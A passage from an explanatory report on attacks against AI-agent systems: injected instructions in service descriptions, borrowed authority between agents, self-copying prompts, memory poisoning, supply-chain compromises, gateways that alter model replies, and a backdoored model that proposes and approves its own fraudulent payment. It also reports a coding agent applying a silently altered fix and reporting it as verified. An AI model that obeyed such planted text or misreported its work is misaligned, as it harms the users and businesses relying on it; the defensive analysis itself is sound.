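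uAgents had a simpler version of the same weakness. It looked up other agents' network addresses in a central directory but did not check that an address belonged to the agent it wanted, so a forged directory could redirect messages to an attacker. In the AP2 software, the flaws included weak checks on who receives a payment and merchant tools that did not authenticate their callers. Three of the 14 were specific to the Python version. The other 11 also affected other versions or followed from the protocol itself.

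The study separates *structural* attacks, which exploit a missing check in the software, from *semantic* attacks, which have to persuade a model. In the tests, structural attacks succeeded every time, except for those that depended on two requests arriving at almost the same moment. This is to be expected, because a program that never checks signatures will accept every forged description, however good its model is.

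The success of semantic attacks depended heavily on the model. In 1,440 trials, the researcher hid a malicious instruction in the description of a payment service. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it every time, Mistral Large nearly every time, and GPT-4o in 68 percent of attempts. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never followed it. Most of these models were already old at the time. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model from 2024, so its resistance probably came from how Anthropic trained it rather than from its size.

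The researcher notified CoralOS, Fetch.ai and Google on 6 July and planned to release the attack code on 4 October, after the usual 90 days for fixes. Antipov describes only tests and mentions no thefts.

A shopping agent may be vulnerable even if it resists overt commands. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) used ordinary-looking product descriptions to steer agents that pay through AP2. Their three attacks succeeded in 90, 56 and 73.3 percent of trials on the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The most successful attack made the agent fetch another user's payment credentials. The researchers found the same weakness in seventeen Google models and in agents built with three unrelated frameworks.

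AP2's signature covers each completed purchase but not the reading and choosing that led to it, so these purchases passed every check although they no longer matched what the user had asked for. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Beyond the Mandate* that messages between agents over A2A also fall outside AP2's protection. If a false card sends the wholesaler's agent to the wrong seller, the payment can still carry a valid signature.

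## Malicious messages and borrowed authority between agents

A false agent card does its damage before two agents start working together. But even if every agent the wholesaler uses is genuine and has logged in properly, the login check establishes only which program sent a message. It doesn't establish who originally made the request or whether a stranger's text prompted it along the way.

### How a request gains rights as it travels

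The wholesaler might split its invoice agent into three, so that no single agent holds every token:

| Agent | What it can do itself | Whose requests it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox agent | Read and send email | Accounts staff |
| Invoice agent | Read orders, edit supplier records | Mailbox agent |
| Payment agent | Pay suppliers up to 10,000 euros | Invoice agent |

A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives a new bank account for the carrier. The mailbox agent treats this as genuine and asks the invoice agent to update the carrier's record. The invoice agent does so, then asks the payment agent to pay the carrier 4,000 euros. The payment agent confirms that the request came from the invoice agent and that the sum is within its limit, then pays the fraudster.

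The fraudster had no rights in this system, and the mailbox agent could not pay anyone. The payment went through on the payment agent's own rights. This is *borrowed authority*, and security engineers call a program in the payment agent's position a *confused deputy*. Yang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ji and colleagues on the same failure in groups of agents, where a low-privilege component gets a high-privilege tool to run by asking in ordinary language. No person approves the steps in between, so the company may find the mistake late and be unable to reverse it.

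If every agent complies with what it is asked, the mailbox agent's effective rights are

rights(mailbox) ∪ rights(invoice) ∪ rights(payment),

which is everything the undivided agent could do. Splitting the agent still helps against theft, because malware in the mailbox agent cannot copy a bank token that is stored elsewhere. It does much less against a misleading request.

A stricter rule would allow an action only if it falls within

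rights(first requester) ∩ rights(acting agent).

To apply this rule, the payment agent must be able to identify who started the chain. Even then, the fraudulent payment could pass. If an accounts clerk told the mailbox agent to process the morning's post, the clerk is the first requester and may well be allowed to pay carriers. The rule would still limit the fraudster to what the clerk could have done, which is an improvement if the clerk can't, for instance, read the payroll.

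One program can borrow another's authority without having to persuade a model of anything. mcp-pinot is a tool server that connects agents to the database system Apache Pinot. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49257*, versions up to 3.0.1 required no login by default and accepted connections on every network interface. The server passed each request on with its own credentials, so anyone who could reach it could use all 14 of its tools, including those that run queries and change table configurations, with the full rights of the server's account. Akamai, whose researchers found the flaw, reports a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

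How much authority a caller can borrow also depends on whose credential the server uses. In July 2026, Google disclosed a flaw in its MCP Toolbox, a tool server that gives agents access to data sources. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the flaw leaked either the user's token or the server account's token, which had broader access, depending on the configuration.

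### Eon's missing field

A company that wants to apply the stricter rule across A2A finds no standard place to put the first requester's name. Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this when it moved parts of its assistant, Buzz, behind A2A, as its engineer Rachel Neriya Schifter describes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026). Buzz answers questions about a company's cloud systems, customers and support cases. A root agent picks a specialist, hands over the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run inside the same service, but Eon had reasons to run three kinds of agent outside it:

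- A triage agent that holds production credentials which, in Schifter's view, Buzz should not hold.
- An agent that manages the shared definitions of a customer's data, such as what counts as an "active customer".
- Agents that customers build themselves, whose source code Eon will never see.

Those definitions can differ by team and region, so the right answer depends on who is asking. If an agent forwards a question to another agent without the asker's identity, the remote agent answers as a service account. That answer can be wrong for the asker and can include data they have no right to see.

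Eon's solution uses the context identifier, an A2A field for grouping the messages of one conversation. Buzz writes the application, user and session into this field, and the remote agent reads them from it. The data agent then consults its catalogue with that user's token, so the answer is limited to what the user's role allows.

However, a name in an identifier is only the sender's claim. If the remote agent chose a token based on that name, a compromised root agent could enter a more senior colleague's name to have that person's token used. Eon can accept this risk more easily than most because it runs both ends of the exchange. Schifter warns others who might copy the method that version 1.0 of A2A advises clients against supplying their own identifiers unless they understand how the server will process them. A customer's own agent might ignore the name.

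A2A's pause for authorisation helps only when the remote agent recognises that it lacks a permission. The wholesaler's payment agent already has all the permissions it needs, so it would have no reason to pause.

Eon is only one company, and Schifter would choose A2A again. But the gap is in the standard, and the Purdue and Texas researchers independently found it along with ten other flaws.

### Altering messages in transit

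An attacker can also alter the messages between agents without attacking the agents themselves. Encryption protects those messages from someone who only taps the network, but not from a gateway or routing agent that relays the carrier's reply.

If the carrier's agent reports that a shipment has not arrived and a compromised intermediary deletes the word "not", the invoice agent releases the payment. As with the account number changed by a malicious PDF package, the model receives nothing that looks suspicious.

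The best measurements come from the related link between agents and models, where Liu, Shou and colleagues found nine third-party gateways inserting code. For messages between agents, the closest evidence is the July study of agent payment systems, in which attacks that exploited missing checks did not require persuading a model.

If the carrier's agent signed its reply, the invoice agent could detect the deleted word, but only in a system designed to forward replies unchanged. Many systems aren't. Eon's root agent, for example, writes a new answer from what the specialist agents return, and a specialist's signature on its own text can't cover that answer. Even without an attacker, a reader can't check a bare statement that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, so Eon wrote an extension to A2A that sends information about the underlying data along with the text. This helps people check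 an honest answer, but it would stop a dishonest intermediary only if the intermediary couldn't rewrite that information too.

### A hostile partner in a long session

A remote agent that has been accepted as a partner can send many messages and read the replies, while a fraudster who emails an invoice gets one attempt and usually sees no reply. Each time the remote agent pauses a task to ask for more information, it adds text to the other agent's context. A hostile carrier's agent could start with reasonable questions about the order, learn from the answers which tools the invoice agent has, and only then ask for something harmful. A2A sets no time limit on paused tasks, so the attacker can keep the conversation open for as long as they like.

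Repetition alone is worth a good deal to an attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 2 percent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 64 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and attempts within one conversation are not independent. A hostile agent can improve its odds by adjusting its wording after each reply, but repeated odd requests may make the other model more likely to refuse or lead someone to notice them in the logs.

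Two experiments in the survey by Yang and colleagues measure parts of this attack. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a model's context with 256 or more turns of invented conversation in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The success rate rises with the number of examples as a power law. The effect could be weaker in a real session, because a hostile partner controls only its own side of the conversation, while the attacker in many-shot jailbreaking writes both.

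The other experiment, MINJA, is closer to the partner's position. Its attacker, like an agent at another company, can only send messages and has no access to the target agent's long-term memory. The attacker attached instructions to harmless-looking queries about a chosen subject and got the agent to save false records, with an average success rate of 76.8 percent. If the invoice agent keeps notes on its suppliers, the hostile carrier could plant a false note in one session and benefit from it weeks later. MINJA's attacker was a user of the agent, though, and developers may let an agent remember less from outside partners than from its own users.

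### Instructions that copy themselves

Some injected text instructs an agent to take a harmful action and to include the same text in its next messages. If the agent complies, the next agent receives the text from a partner it already trusts, and the process repeats. Yang and colleagues call this the "Viral Agent Loop" and stress that it requires no flaw in any program's code. Package worms, by contrast, need a stolen publishing token each time they spread.

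Whether such a text spreads depends on the expected number of new infections that each infected agent causes:

R = k × p

Suppose an infected agent contacts k other agents while the text is still in its context or memory, and each contacted agent complies and passes the text on with probability p. Each infected agent then causes an expected R = kp new infections, so an outbreak that starts with one agent produces an expected R^n new infections in round n. As with package worms, the threshold is R = 1. Below it, the outbreak dies out after an expected total of 1/(1 − R) infections, including the first.

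The July study of payment systems gives measured values for part of p. The table uses three of the study's results on hidden instructions and assumes, for illustration, that each agent contacts three others and that half of the agents that comply also pass the text on intact.

| Model in every agent | Followed the instruction (measured) | R (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 3 × 1.00 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
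| GPT-4o | 68% | 3 × 0.68 × 0.5 = 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0 |

At an R of 1.5, the tenth round alone would bring about 58 new infections, compared with little more than one at an R of 1.02. If half the agents ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other half Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they mixed freely, R would be 0.75 and the expected total would be only four infections.

Memory can undo that advantage. An agent that saves the text to its notes may contact nine other agents before somebody deletes it, which would raise R in the mixed group from 0.75 to 2.25. The measured rates also apply only roughly here, because the models in the July study read a description from a service, and they might be more or less willing to follow a message from an agent they already work with.

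The average number of contacts per agent can also mislead. In a layout like Eon's, with one root agent and twenty specialists that talk only to it, the average is about 1.9, but an infected specialist can reach only the root agent, while an infected root agent can reach all twenty specialists. The spread then ends because the specialists have no new agents to infect, unless one of them also talks to another company's agents.

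Researchers have studied chains of agents much less than single agents. Of the 98 sources Truong-Le and colleagues kept, four came from a separate search for attacks that spread between agents. Their broader searches may have found other such papers, but the imbalance is large.

### Mohiuddin's findings

The work of security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin brought these chains to wider public attention in October 2026. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) explains that Mohiuddin demonstrated chains in which an injected instruction enters one component, which passes it on as an ordinary work request. The next component may check the request less strictly than outside input because it comes from a trusted component. Mohiuddin calls the technique *protocol pivoting*.

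The best-documented flaw, in Google's MCP Toolbox, is a case of *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker could not send directly. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin with the discovery and gives the affected versions as 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The Toolbox can fetch data from a web service that the developers have chosen, and the agent supplies part of the address. A crafted value in that part could make the service reply with a redirect, which the Toolbox followed without checking the destination. The request could then reach an internal system that accepts connections only from inside the company.

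Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 and, according to Antipov, fixed it in version 1.5.0. An attacker could exploit it without a login or any action by a user. When Google published the record on 31 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. Antipov also reports a less severe flaw, scored at 2.7, in a tool server from the security company Rapid7. That flaw let an attacker insert data into a database-style query.

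In May, Mohiuddin had published broader figures from a scan of a sample of public tool servers in a blog post, *The security problem nobody is talking about* (Mohiuddin, 2026). About 30 percent of the servers had what looked like a serious credential leak in their example configurations, about 15 percent exposed an administration or debugging page without a login, and about 8 percent had tool descriptions that resembled prompt injection. The post doesn't give the sample size, and the scanner searched descriptions for fixed phrases, which can also match innocent text.

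In June, Mohiuddin filed a more formal document under the name Syed, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that sets many internet standards. It is more cautious than the blog post, reporting results only from test servers deliberately built with the flaws and leaving validation on production systems to future work.

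### New attack or old flaws

*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a May preprint, makes the strongest claim to novelty. It argues that MCP and A2A each have a security model that assumes the protocol operates alone, and it defines a "new attack class" in which an attacker enters through one protocol and exploits the trust between them to reach capabilities available only through another. Its three scenarios are: moving from a tool to another agent through delegation, impersonating an agent to gain access to tools, and planting text in one protocol that changes behaviour in the other. Defenders who examine each protocol separately could miss all three.

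Mohiuddin's blog post adds that prompt injection into an agent differs from older web attacks because the model, rather than a database or browser, interprets the text. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't separate protocol pivoting from prompt injection.

The confirmed flaws support the other side of the dispute. Google classified its own as ordinary server-side request forgery, which web developers have known about for years. Akamai found unchecked input in database queries, missing logins and exposed data across three tool servers, including mcp-pinot, and describes these as common types of flaw. The Google flaw works with a single agent and a single tool server, so it confirms that an attacker could reach internal systems through a tool but does not test whether crossing from one protocol to another adds anything. Even the Syed draft calls pivoting a pattern of lateral movement, the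 usual term for an intruder moving from one machine to the next, and acknowledges earlier work on pivoting between tools that share an agent's context.

Truong-Le and colleagues do not count an attack as new merely because it passes through several stages or has several effects. They have a separate class for attacks between agents, but an attack belongs there only if the interaction between agents is central to it. The wholesaler's fraud qualifies because the mailbox agent could not have paid anyone by itself. The change of protocol is incidental, since the same fraud would work if all three agents communicated only over A2A. Delegation is therefore a better candidate for the new element than the change of protocol, but even delegation repeats the confused deputy problem, with a model's judgement replacing a program's fixed rules.

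The label affects who must fix the problem. A publisher can fix a redirect flaw once for all its users. Nobody can ship a similar update for borrowed authority, because only the wholesaler knows which agent should be allowed to request which payment. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that MCP's July 2026 revision has also moved more of this work from the protocol to the developers who use it.

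## The state and criminal groups behind the attacks

Investigators have publicly identified the attackers in only some of these cases. They attribute the best-known attacks of 2026 to North Korean groups and to the criminal group TeamPCP, which compromised Trivy and then LiteLLM in March.

### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators look for details that a new attack shares with earlier ones. They compare the attacker's servers, the malware's code, the routes that stolen money takes, and working habits such as a particular kind of fake job offer. A shared detail counts for more if few other attackers would have produced it:

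odds after the clue = odds before the clue × P(clue | this group) / P(clue | someone else)

Suppose a group always rents its servers from one hosting company, and a fifth of all other attackers do too. Finding a server there multiplies the odds that the group was responsible by five. Finding malware that only one in a thousand other attackers could have obtained would multiply those odds by a thousand. These factors can be multiplied together only if the clues are independent. Two servers rented through the same account are not independent, so they count as closer to one clue than two.

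The security journalist Krebs (2026) reports in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* that the source code of the third version of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared online in May. Finding that code in an attack had been good evidence that TeamPCP was behind it, but once the code was public, anyone could have used it.

### The Axios compromise

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week. Many other packages depend on it, so an agent written in JavaScript may include Axios even if the agent's developers didn't choose it.

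The attackers first targeted Jason Saayman, the project's lead maintainer. They posed as the founder of a well-known company and invited Saayman to a real Slack workspace with the company's branding and channels full of LinkedIn posts, according to Saayman's post-mortem, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). During a Microsoft Teams call that followed, Saayman saw a prompt to install a supposedly missing software component, which was a program for controlling the computer remotely, the IT news site Techzine reports.

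On 31 March 2026, the attackers used a maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of Axios. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package in Supply* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), a Google analysis from the same day, dates the attack to between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC. At the average rate, people and build servers download Axios about 1.8 million times in three hours. The number of infected machines must be much lower, because many of those downloads would have been older versions.

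Both releases added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose installation script ran automatically. The script downloaded the Windows, macOS or Linux version of a program, then tried to delete itself and restore a clean copy of the file that had launched it. The program contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions. It could list files, run commands and start other programs, so the attackers could decide later what to do with each machine.

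Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, Google's name for a North Korean group that has pursued money since at least 2018. Their best evidence is that the program's code, WAVESHAPER.V2, is a successor to malware that Google had already attributed to the group. Both versions contact their server in the same pattern, use the same temporary folders, and send the browser label of Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP, which is unusual for a Mac. Someone had also connected to the attackers' server through a VPN node that UNC1069 had used before, and the group had used other servers on the same hosting network. This evidence is weaker because VPN services and hosting networks have many customers.

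Saayman also recognised the group's approach, writing that it matched one Google had documented earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*). This is weaker evidence than the code because an imitator could have read the same description. TeamPCP was an obvious suspect, having attacked LiteLLM a week before, but Datadog Security Labs judged "with reasonable confidence" that the campaigns were unrelated because the methods differed.

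### Amazon's attribution of earlier package attacks

Four months later, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, attributed the Axios compromise and three older ones to a single group in *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*. Security firms use several names for the group, including Sapphire Sleet, Stardust Chollima and BlueNoroff. MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, dates the announcement to 29 July, and AWS corrected a detail on 11 August.

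The earliest of the four was typo-crypto, a little-used npm package that the group infected in March 2025. Its malware ran only when the package received an input starting with a particular value. AWS thinks the group was practising. In September 2025, the group compromised two far more popular packages, debug and chalk, by deceiving a maintainer, as it later did with Axios. AWS cites an estimate by Wiz that the malicious versions affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

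AWS has only medium confidence in the attribution. Its evidence is reused code, similar methods and information about the attackers' servers. The methods are weak evidence on their own, since TeamPCP's worms also used installation scripts. For typo-crypto, AWS published a domain, a server address and file fingerprints that other researchers can check. It published nothing comparable for debug and chalk, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement for those two.

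### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within hours, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it suspected the breach involved a single engineer's laptop. Its 3 November report describes an operation that began in June. AsiaOne summarised that report in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose title gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

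According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, the attack began when a member of Binance's wallet development team wanted to try an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing developers' software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallet team.

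In September, someone claiming to be a project director contacted another engineer through a genuine job site. After interviews with a fake HR representative and a fake chief executive, the engineer received a programming assignment. Installing the assignment ran malicious code that replaced a real development tool with one that took commands from the attackers.

On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to start the theft. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

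Landymore calls the AI tool "hijacked", while AsiaOne's summary says only that the attackers used it, a difference that matters for defence. If the tool was working normally and accepted requests from a logged-in engineer's computer, the attackers used the engineer's authority, as in the wholesaler's fraudulent payment. If they altered the tool, they compromised a component. The evidence may be incomplete, since according to Binance's chief executive the attackers' software destroyed itself and its traces as it went.

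Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the attackers' use of the victim's AI, and that they needed none of their own. The other steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. He calls the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as large. Ten days before the attackers used Binance's tool, somebody took the LiteLLM owner's token from an experimental agent platform, though that attacker needed only the agents' credential and did not have to use the agents themselves.

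The FBI blamed North Korea within two days of the theft, naming a group it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft, urges crypto industry to block transactions* that the FBI published the addresses holding the stolen funds and asked the industry to block them. Transfers between such addresses are public, so analysts can follow the money, but to identify an address's owner, investigators have to connect the address to earlier thefts or recognise how the owner moves money.

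In this case, the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually sells stolen funds to Chinese money launderers almost immediately. If so, later transfers would reveal more about the launderers' habits than the thieves', although the quick sale itself distinguishes the group.

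Past attributions also affect new ones. According to the blockchain firm Chainalysis, North Korea caused almost 90 percent of cryptocurrency losses from hacking in 2026. That makes North Korea a sensible first suspect in any large theft, but the percentage is based on earlier attributions, so a mistake in those would carry over to new ones.

### TeamPCP

Accounts of TeamPCP's structure differ. Austin Larsen, the lead author of Google's Axios analysis, described it to Krebs as a community of skilled individuals without a single operator. The threat intelligence firm Flare concluded with high confidence that one man ran it. The group became widely known in late 2025, but *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos* (Otto, 2026) cites research by Oligo Security that dates its attacks back to 2020.

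Otto also attributes the February theft of Trivy's token to TeamPCP. SOCRadar traced that theft to the agent hackerbot-claw, which the group may have operated, or it may have acquired the token from whoever did. After its March attacks, the group attacked libraries in May, including those of TanStack, UiPath and Mistral AI. That month it also claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 repositories at GitHub, after a GitHub developer installed an infected extension.

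TeamPCP makes money by extorting companies whose data it has stolen. It has also tried to buy access from other criminals. After the worm's source code appeared in May, the group offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used it to carry out the largest supply-chain attack. It scored entrants by how many downloads their compromised packages had. The prize was small because the contest was mainly meant to recruit people. According to the security firm Dataminr, which Krebs quotes, TeamPCP said it would pay much more for valuable access.

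Investigators estimate that the campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials and cost victims hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. The group's income is unknown. One charge against an alleged member concerns criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more, but that figure is a legal threshold, not an estimate of earnings.

Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, over the TeamPCP supply-chain attacks on 26 August 2026. The police allege that both were "principal participants" and received payment in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The police have not ruled out further arrests.

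Flare's evidence against the younger man came mostly from reused personal details. Its researchers started with a GitHub alias and found a profile that listed the worm's command server, along with an account in the man's real name. A password connected to a school email address led them to more accounts, including a gaming profile with the same cat picture as one of TeamPCP's Telegram identities. A picture is easy to copy, so the link to the command server is the stronger clue.

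### Cases without a named attacker

Nobody has publicly attributed the malicious releases of LiteLLM in October or of the agent frameworks in November. The LiteLLM release came eight weeks after the arrests. TeamPCP is a possible suspect because it had attacked LiteLLM before, but a gateway that holds many keys would attract other thieves too. The agent-framework attacker collected stolen data through a free public service, so investigators had no rented server to compare with earlier attacks.

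Russia's foreign intelligence service carried out the SolarWinds operation before companies widely used agents. None of the attributed attacks on agent components described here has been linked to the Russian or Chinese state. This does not establish that such operations are rare, because spies have good reason to avoid detection and no stolen money to launder. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for more than a year.

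### What the attackers wanted

| Attacker | Main aim | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| UNC1069, Axios | Money | Remote control of computers that installed the package |
| TraderTraitor, Binance | Money | Cryptocurrency |
| TeamPCP | Money | Credentials and data for extortion |
| Russian foreign intelligence, SolarWinds | Espionage | Access to selected networks |

Sabotage is missing from the table because none of these groups set out mainly to damage its victims' systems.

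In the large incidents involving agent software, attackers mostly stole secrets and did not change what the agents did. This is true of agent-framework, both LiteLLM attacks, the MemTensor packages and the main ClawHub campaign. The documented attempts to change agents' behavior were smaller and include the money-radar skill with its affiliate links, the skill that pooled cryptocurrency, and the nine third-party gateways that inserted code.

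Stealing secrets is easier to repeat than manipulating an agent's decisions. The same program can search thousands of machines for keys, and the attacker doesn't need to know what any of the agents do. To redirect the wholesaler's payments, an attacker would have to learn how its invoice agent works, and the carrier would eventually complain about the missing money. The record may still understate attacks that manipulate decisions, because scanners look for credential stealers and a company may mistake a manipulated decision for an ordinary model error.

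### What a patient state could attempt

A state seeking intelligence or sabotage could use the same access differently. The possibilities below are inferences from the groups' aims and methods, and no state has been publicly documented attacking agents in these ways.

A state could maintain a useful agent package for years before adding anything malicious because, unlike a criminal group, it can pay programmers without eventually earning money from their work. AWS already sees attackers maintain genuine packages for weeks or months to gain users' trust, and others split malicious code among several packages that each look harmless.

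An attacker could also ignore most of the organizations it could reach. The SolarWinds intruders pursued less than 0.6 percent of the customers available to them, which gave defenders fewer chances to notice. With similar access to an agent's memory, a spy could quietly copy a ministry's questions and documents for years. A saboteur could leave the agents working normally until a crisis, then make them misroute deliveries or approve the wrong orders. Poisoning a model's training data would require even more patience, because the attacker would have to wait for the next model.

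Waiting is risky, but a state can spread the risk. If defenders have a 5 percent chance of finding a hidden foothold each month, it survives two years with probability

0.95^24 ≈ 0.29.

With ten independent footholds, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − 0.29)^10 ≈ 0.97.

The 5 percent figure is invented, and discovering one foothold could expose others that share its code or servers. A criminal with a stolen token has more reason to use it quickly, before its owner replaces it. But a large enough payout can make thieves patient too, as with the Binance thieves, who prepared for almost five months.

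## Why defences inside the agent do not stop these attacks

A company worried about its agent can choose a model with better safety training, filter the text going in and out, and require approval for risky actions. These agent-level defences help against some attacks, but an intruder with a foothold in a package or a gateway may never encounter them. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent-level defence can act only on what passes through the model, its filters or its approval prompts.
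2. Much of what happens in an agent deployment, such as a package reading a token, passes through none of these.
3. The defence itself runs on packages, weights and a machine that other people made or control.
4. An attacker who controls one of those can act where the defence has nothing to examine, or can change the defence.

The second step has a simple mathematical form. Let O be everything a filter receives. If an attack leaves the probability of every possible O unchanged, then

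P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm | no attack).

The text is the same in an attack as in an ordinary request, so a filter that raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary requests will also flag 1 percent of attacks. A better filter would not help.

Chu states a general version as a theorem: a control at one layer of a deployment cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is nearly true by definition, so its practical importance depends on how many real attacks stay within one layer. The theorem does not cover a poisoned tool description, for example, because that attack crosses from the tools to the model.

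### The trusted computing base

A system's *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that can break its security if they are faulty or hostile. A fault in any other part should not give an intruder more rights than the security policy allows, so a smaller base is safer.

The wholesaler could add a filter that inspects every payment the invoice agent proposes, but it would still have to trust everyone it trusted before. The filter's trusted computing base includes its own weights, Python, the operating system and every package loaded into the same process. If the filter consults a model through a gateway, the base also includes the gateway.

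Early work on secure computers for the US military required that a mechanism that checks access must be tamper-proof, must check every access, and must be small enough to analyse and test completely. A filter built on a language model will often fail all three requirements. Another package in the same process can alter it, malware can contact the bank without calling it, and nobody can completely test billions of weights.

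### Thompson's compiler

The best-known account of how far this trust extends is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson described an attack through a compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run. He altered the C compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and make the compiled version accept an extra password.

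Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change. But the C compiler is written in C, so an existing copy has to compile each new one. Thompson added a second change, which recognised the compiler's source and inserted both changes into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both changes from the source. The infected compiler then turned clean source into another infected compiler, and the login program went on accepting the extra password.

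"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded, adding that such flaws become harder to detect at lower levels, such as the code built into hardware. Similarly, SolarWinds and the October release of LiteLLM had clean source code but a malicious product. Asking an agent's model whether the deployment is safe has the same weakness as rereading the login program's source, because the problem may be in a part the model cannot inspect.

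A wholesaler cannot follow Thompson's rule literally, because it cannot write its own operating system or train its own model. *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004) draws a more practical lesson, that important systems need independent technical and procedural limits on what they can do.

A doctoral dissertation, cited in a note to an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture, describes a countermeasure. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output bit by bit with the suspect compiler. This works unless both compilers contain the same hidden change. A company normally cannot check a model this way, because outsiders seldom have the training data and settings needed to rebuild it.

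### Malware that runs before the agent

The credential stealer in Microsoft's agent framework ran whenever Python started, even if no agent was running. A model that refused every malicious request would not have protected the keys, because the theft involved no prompt, reply or tool call. No approval request would have appeared either, because the agent had not proposed any action.

Malware in the agent's process could also disable a defence. Python lets one package replace another's functions while a program runs, so a malicious package could make the payment filter approve everything. Malware that only steals keys does not need to do this.

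Safety training can help earlier if the agent chooses the package itself. A coding agent may decline to install a three-day-old library with an odd name. It has much less reason to hesitate over a new version of a package it already uses, such as the malicious releases of agent-framework and LiteLLM. The blog post *The Supply Chain Is the Attack Surface* recommends monitoring outgoing connections from the operating system.

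### A reply changed after the model wrote it

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rewriting the Response Path* that "alignment constrains what the model generates, but the agent executes what it receives." They tested a gateway that waits for the model's reply and then changes only the part the agent will carry out. The gateway can also send the altered draft back to the same model to rewrite the surrounding text, so that the style does not reveal the change.

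In one experiment, Claude Code had to fix a bug in the web framework Django. The model returned a correct fix, but the gateway changed one line, which reopened a way for attackers to run scripts in a visitor's browser. Claude Code applied the altered version and, after all the tests passed, reported a verified fix.

On a benchmark of general agent tasks, the gateway redirected agents in 89.1 percent of cases, averaged over five models, while direct prompt injection succeeded in 42.6 percent. Luo and colleagues caution that the two rates are not a fair comparison, because an injection has to persuade the model and the gateway does not. The difference does show that training a model to resist injection offers no protection against attacks further along the path.

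Defences on the agent's side did somewhat better. On a second benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6, four such defences each lowered the attack's success rate from 74.6 percent to between 45.6 and 52.9 percent. Each also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 87.2 percent to between 37.9 and 71.9 percent.

One of the four, CaMeL, has the agent run a restricted program that the model writes. It held the attack's success rate to about 14.5 percent, but the rate rose to 50.1 percent when the researchers put the malicious step inside that program. CaMeL's designers built it to defend against prompt injection and assumed that the program came from the model.

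Detectors for altered code caught at most 30 percent of the changes. Liu and colleagues, who measured malicious gateways in the wild, had more success with screening that, according to Blake Crosley, flagged 89 percent of plain insertions and about half of those designed to evade it. Much of the gap is probably due to the kind of change, since a command to download a stranger's program is easier to spot in a reply than one altered line in a bug fix, which looks like ordinary code.

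### A backdoored model that checks itself

Some agents have a model review each planned action. Suppose the reviewer normally misses one bad payment in ten. If the wholesaler's model proposes a bad payment with probability a, the payment goes through with probability

a × 0.1,

but only if the two errors are independent. If the same backdoored model does both jobs and the trigger is in the invoice, the attacker can train it to propose the payment and then approve it. The probability is then close to a.

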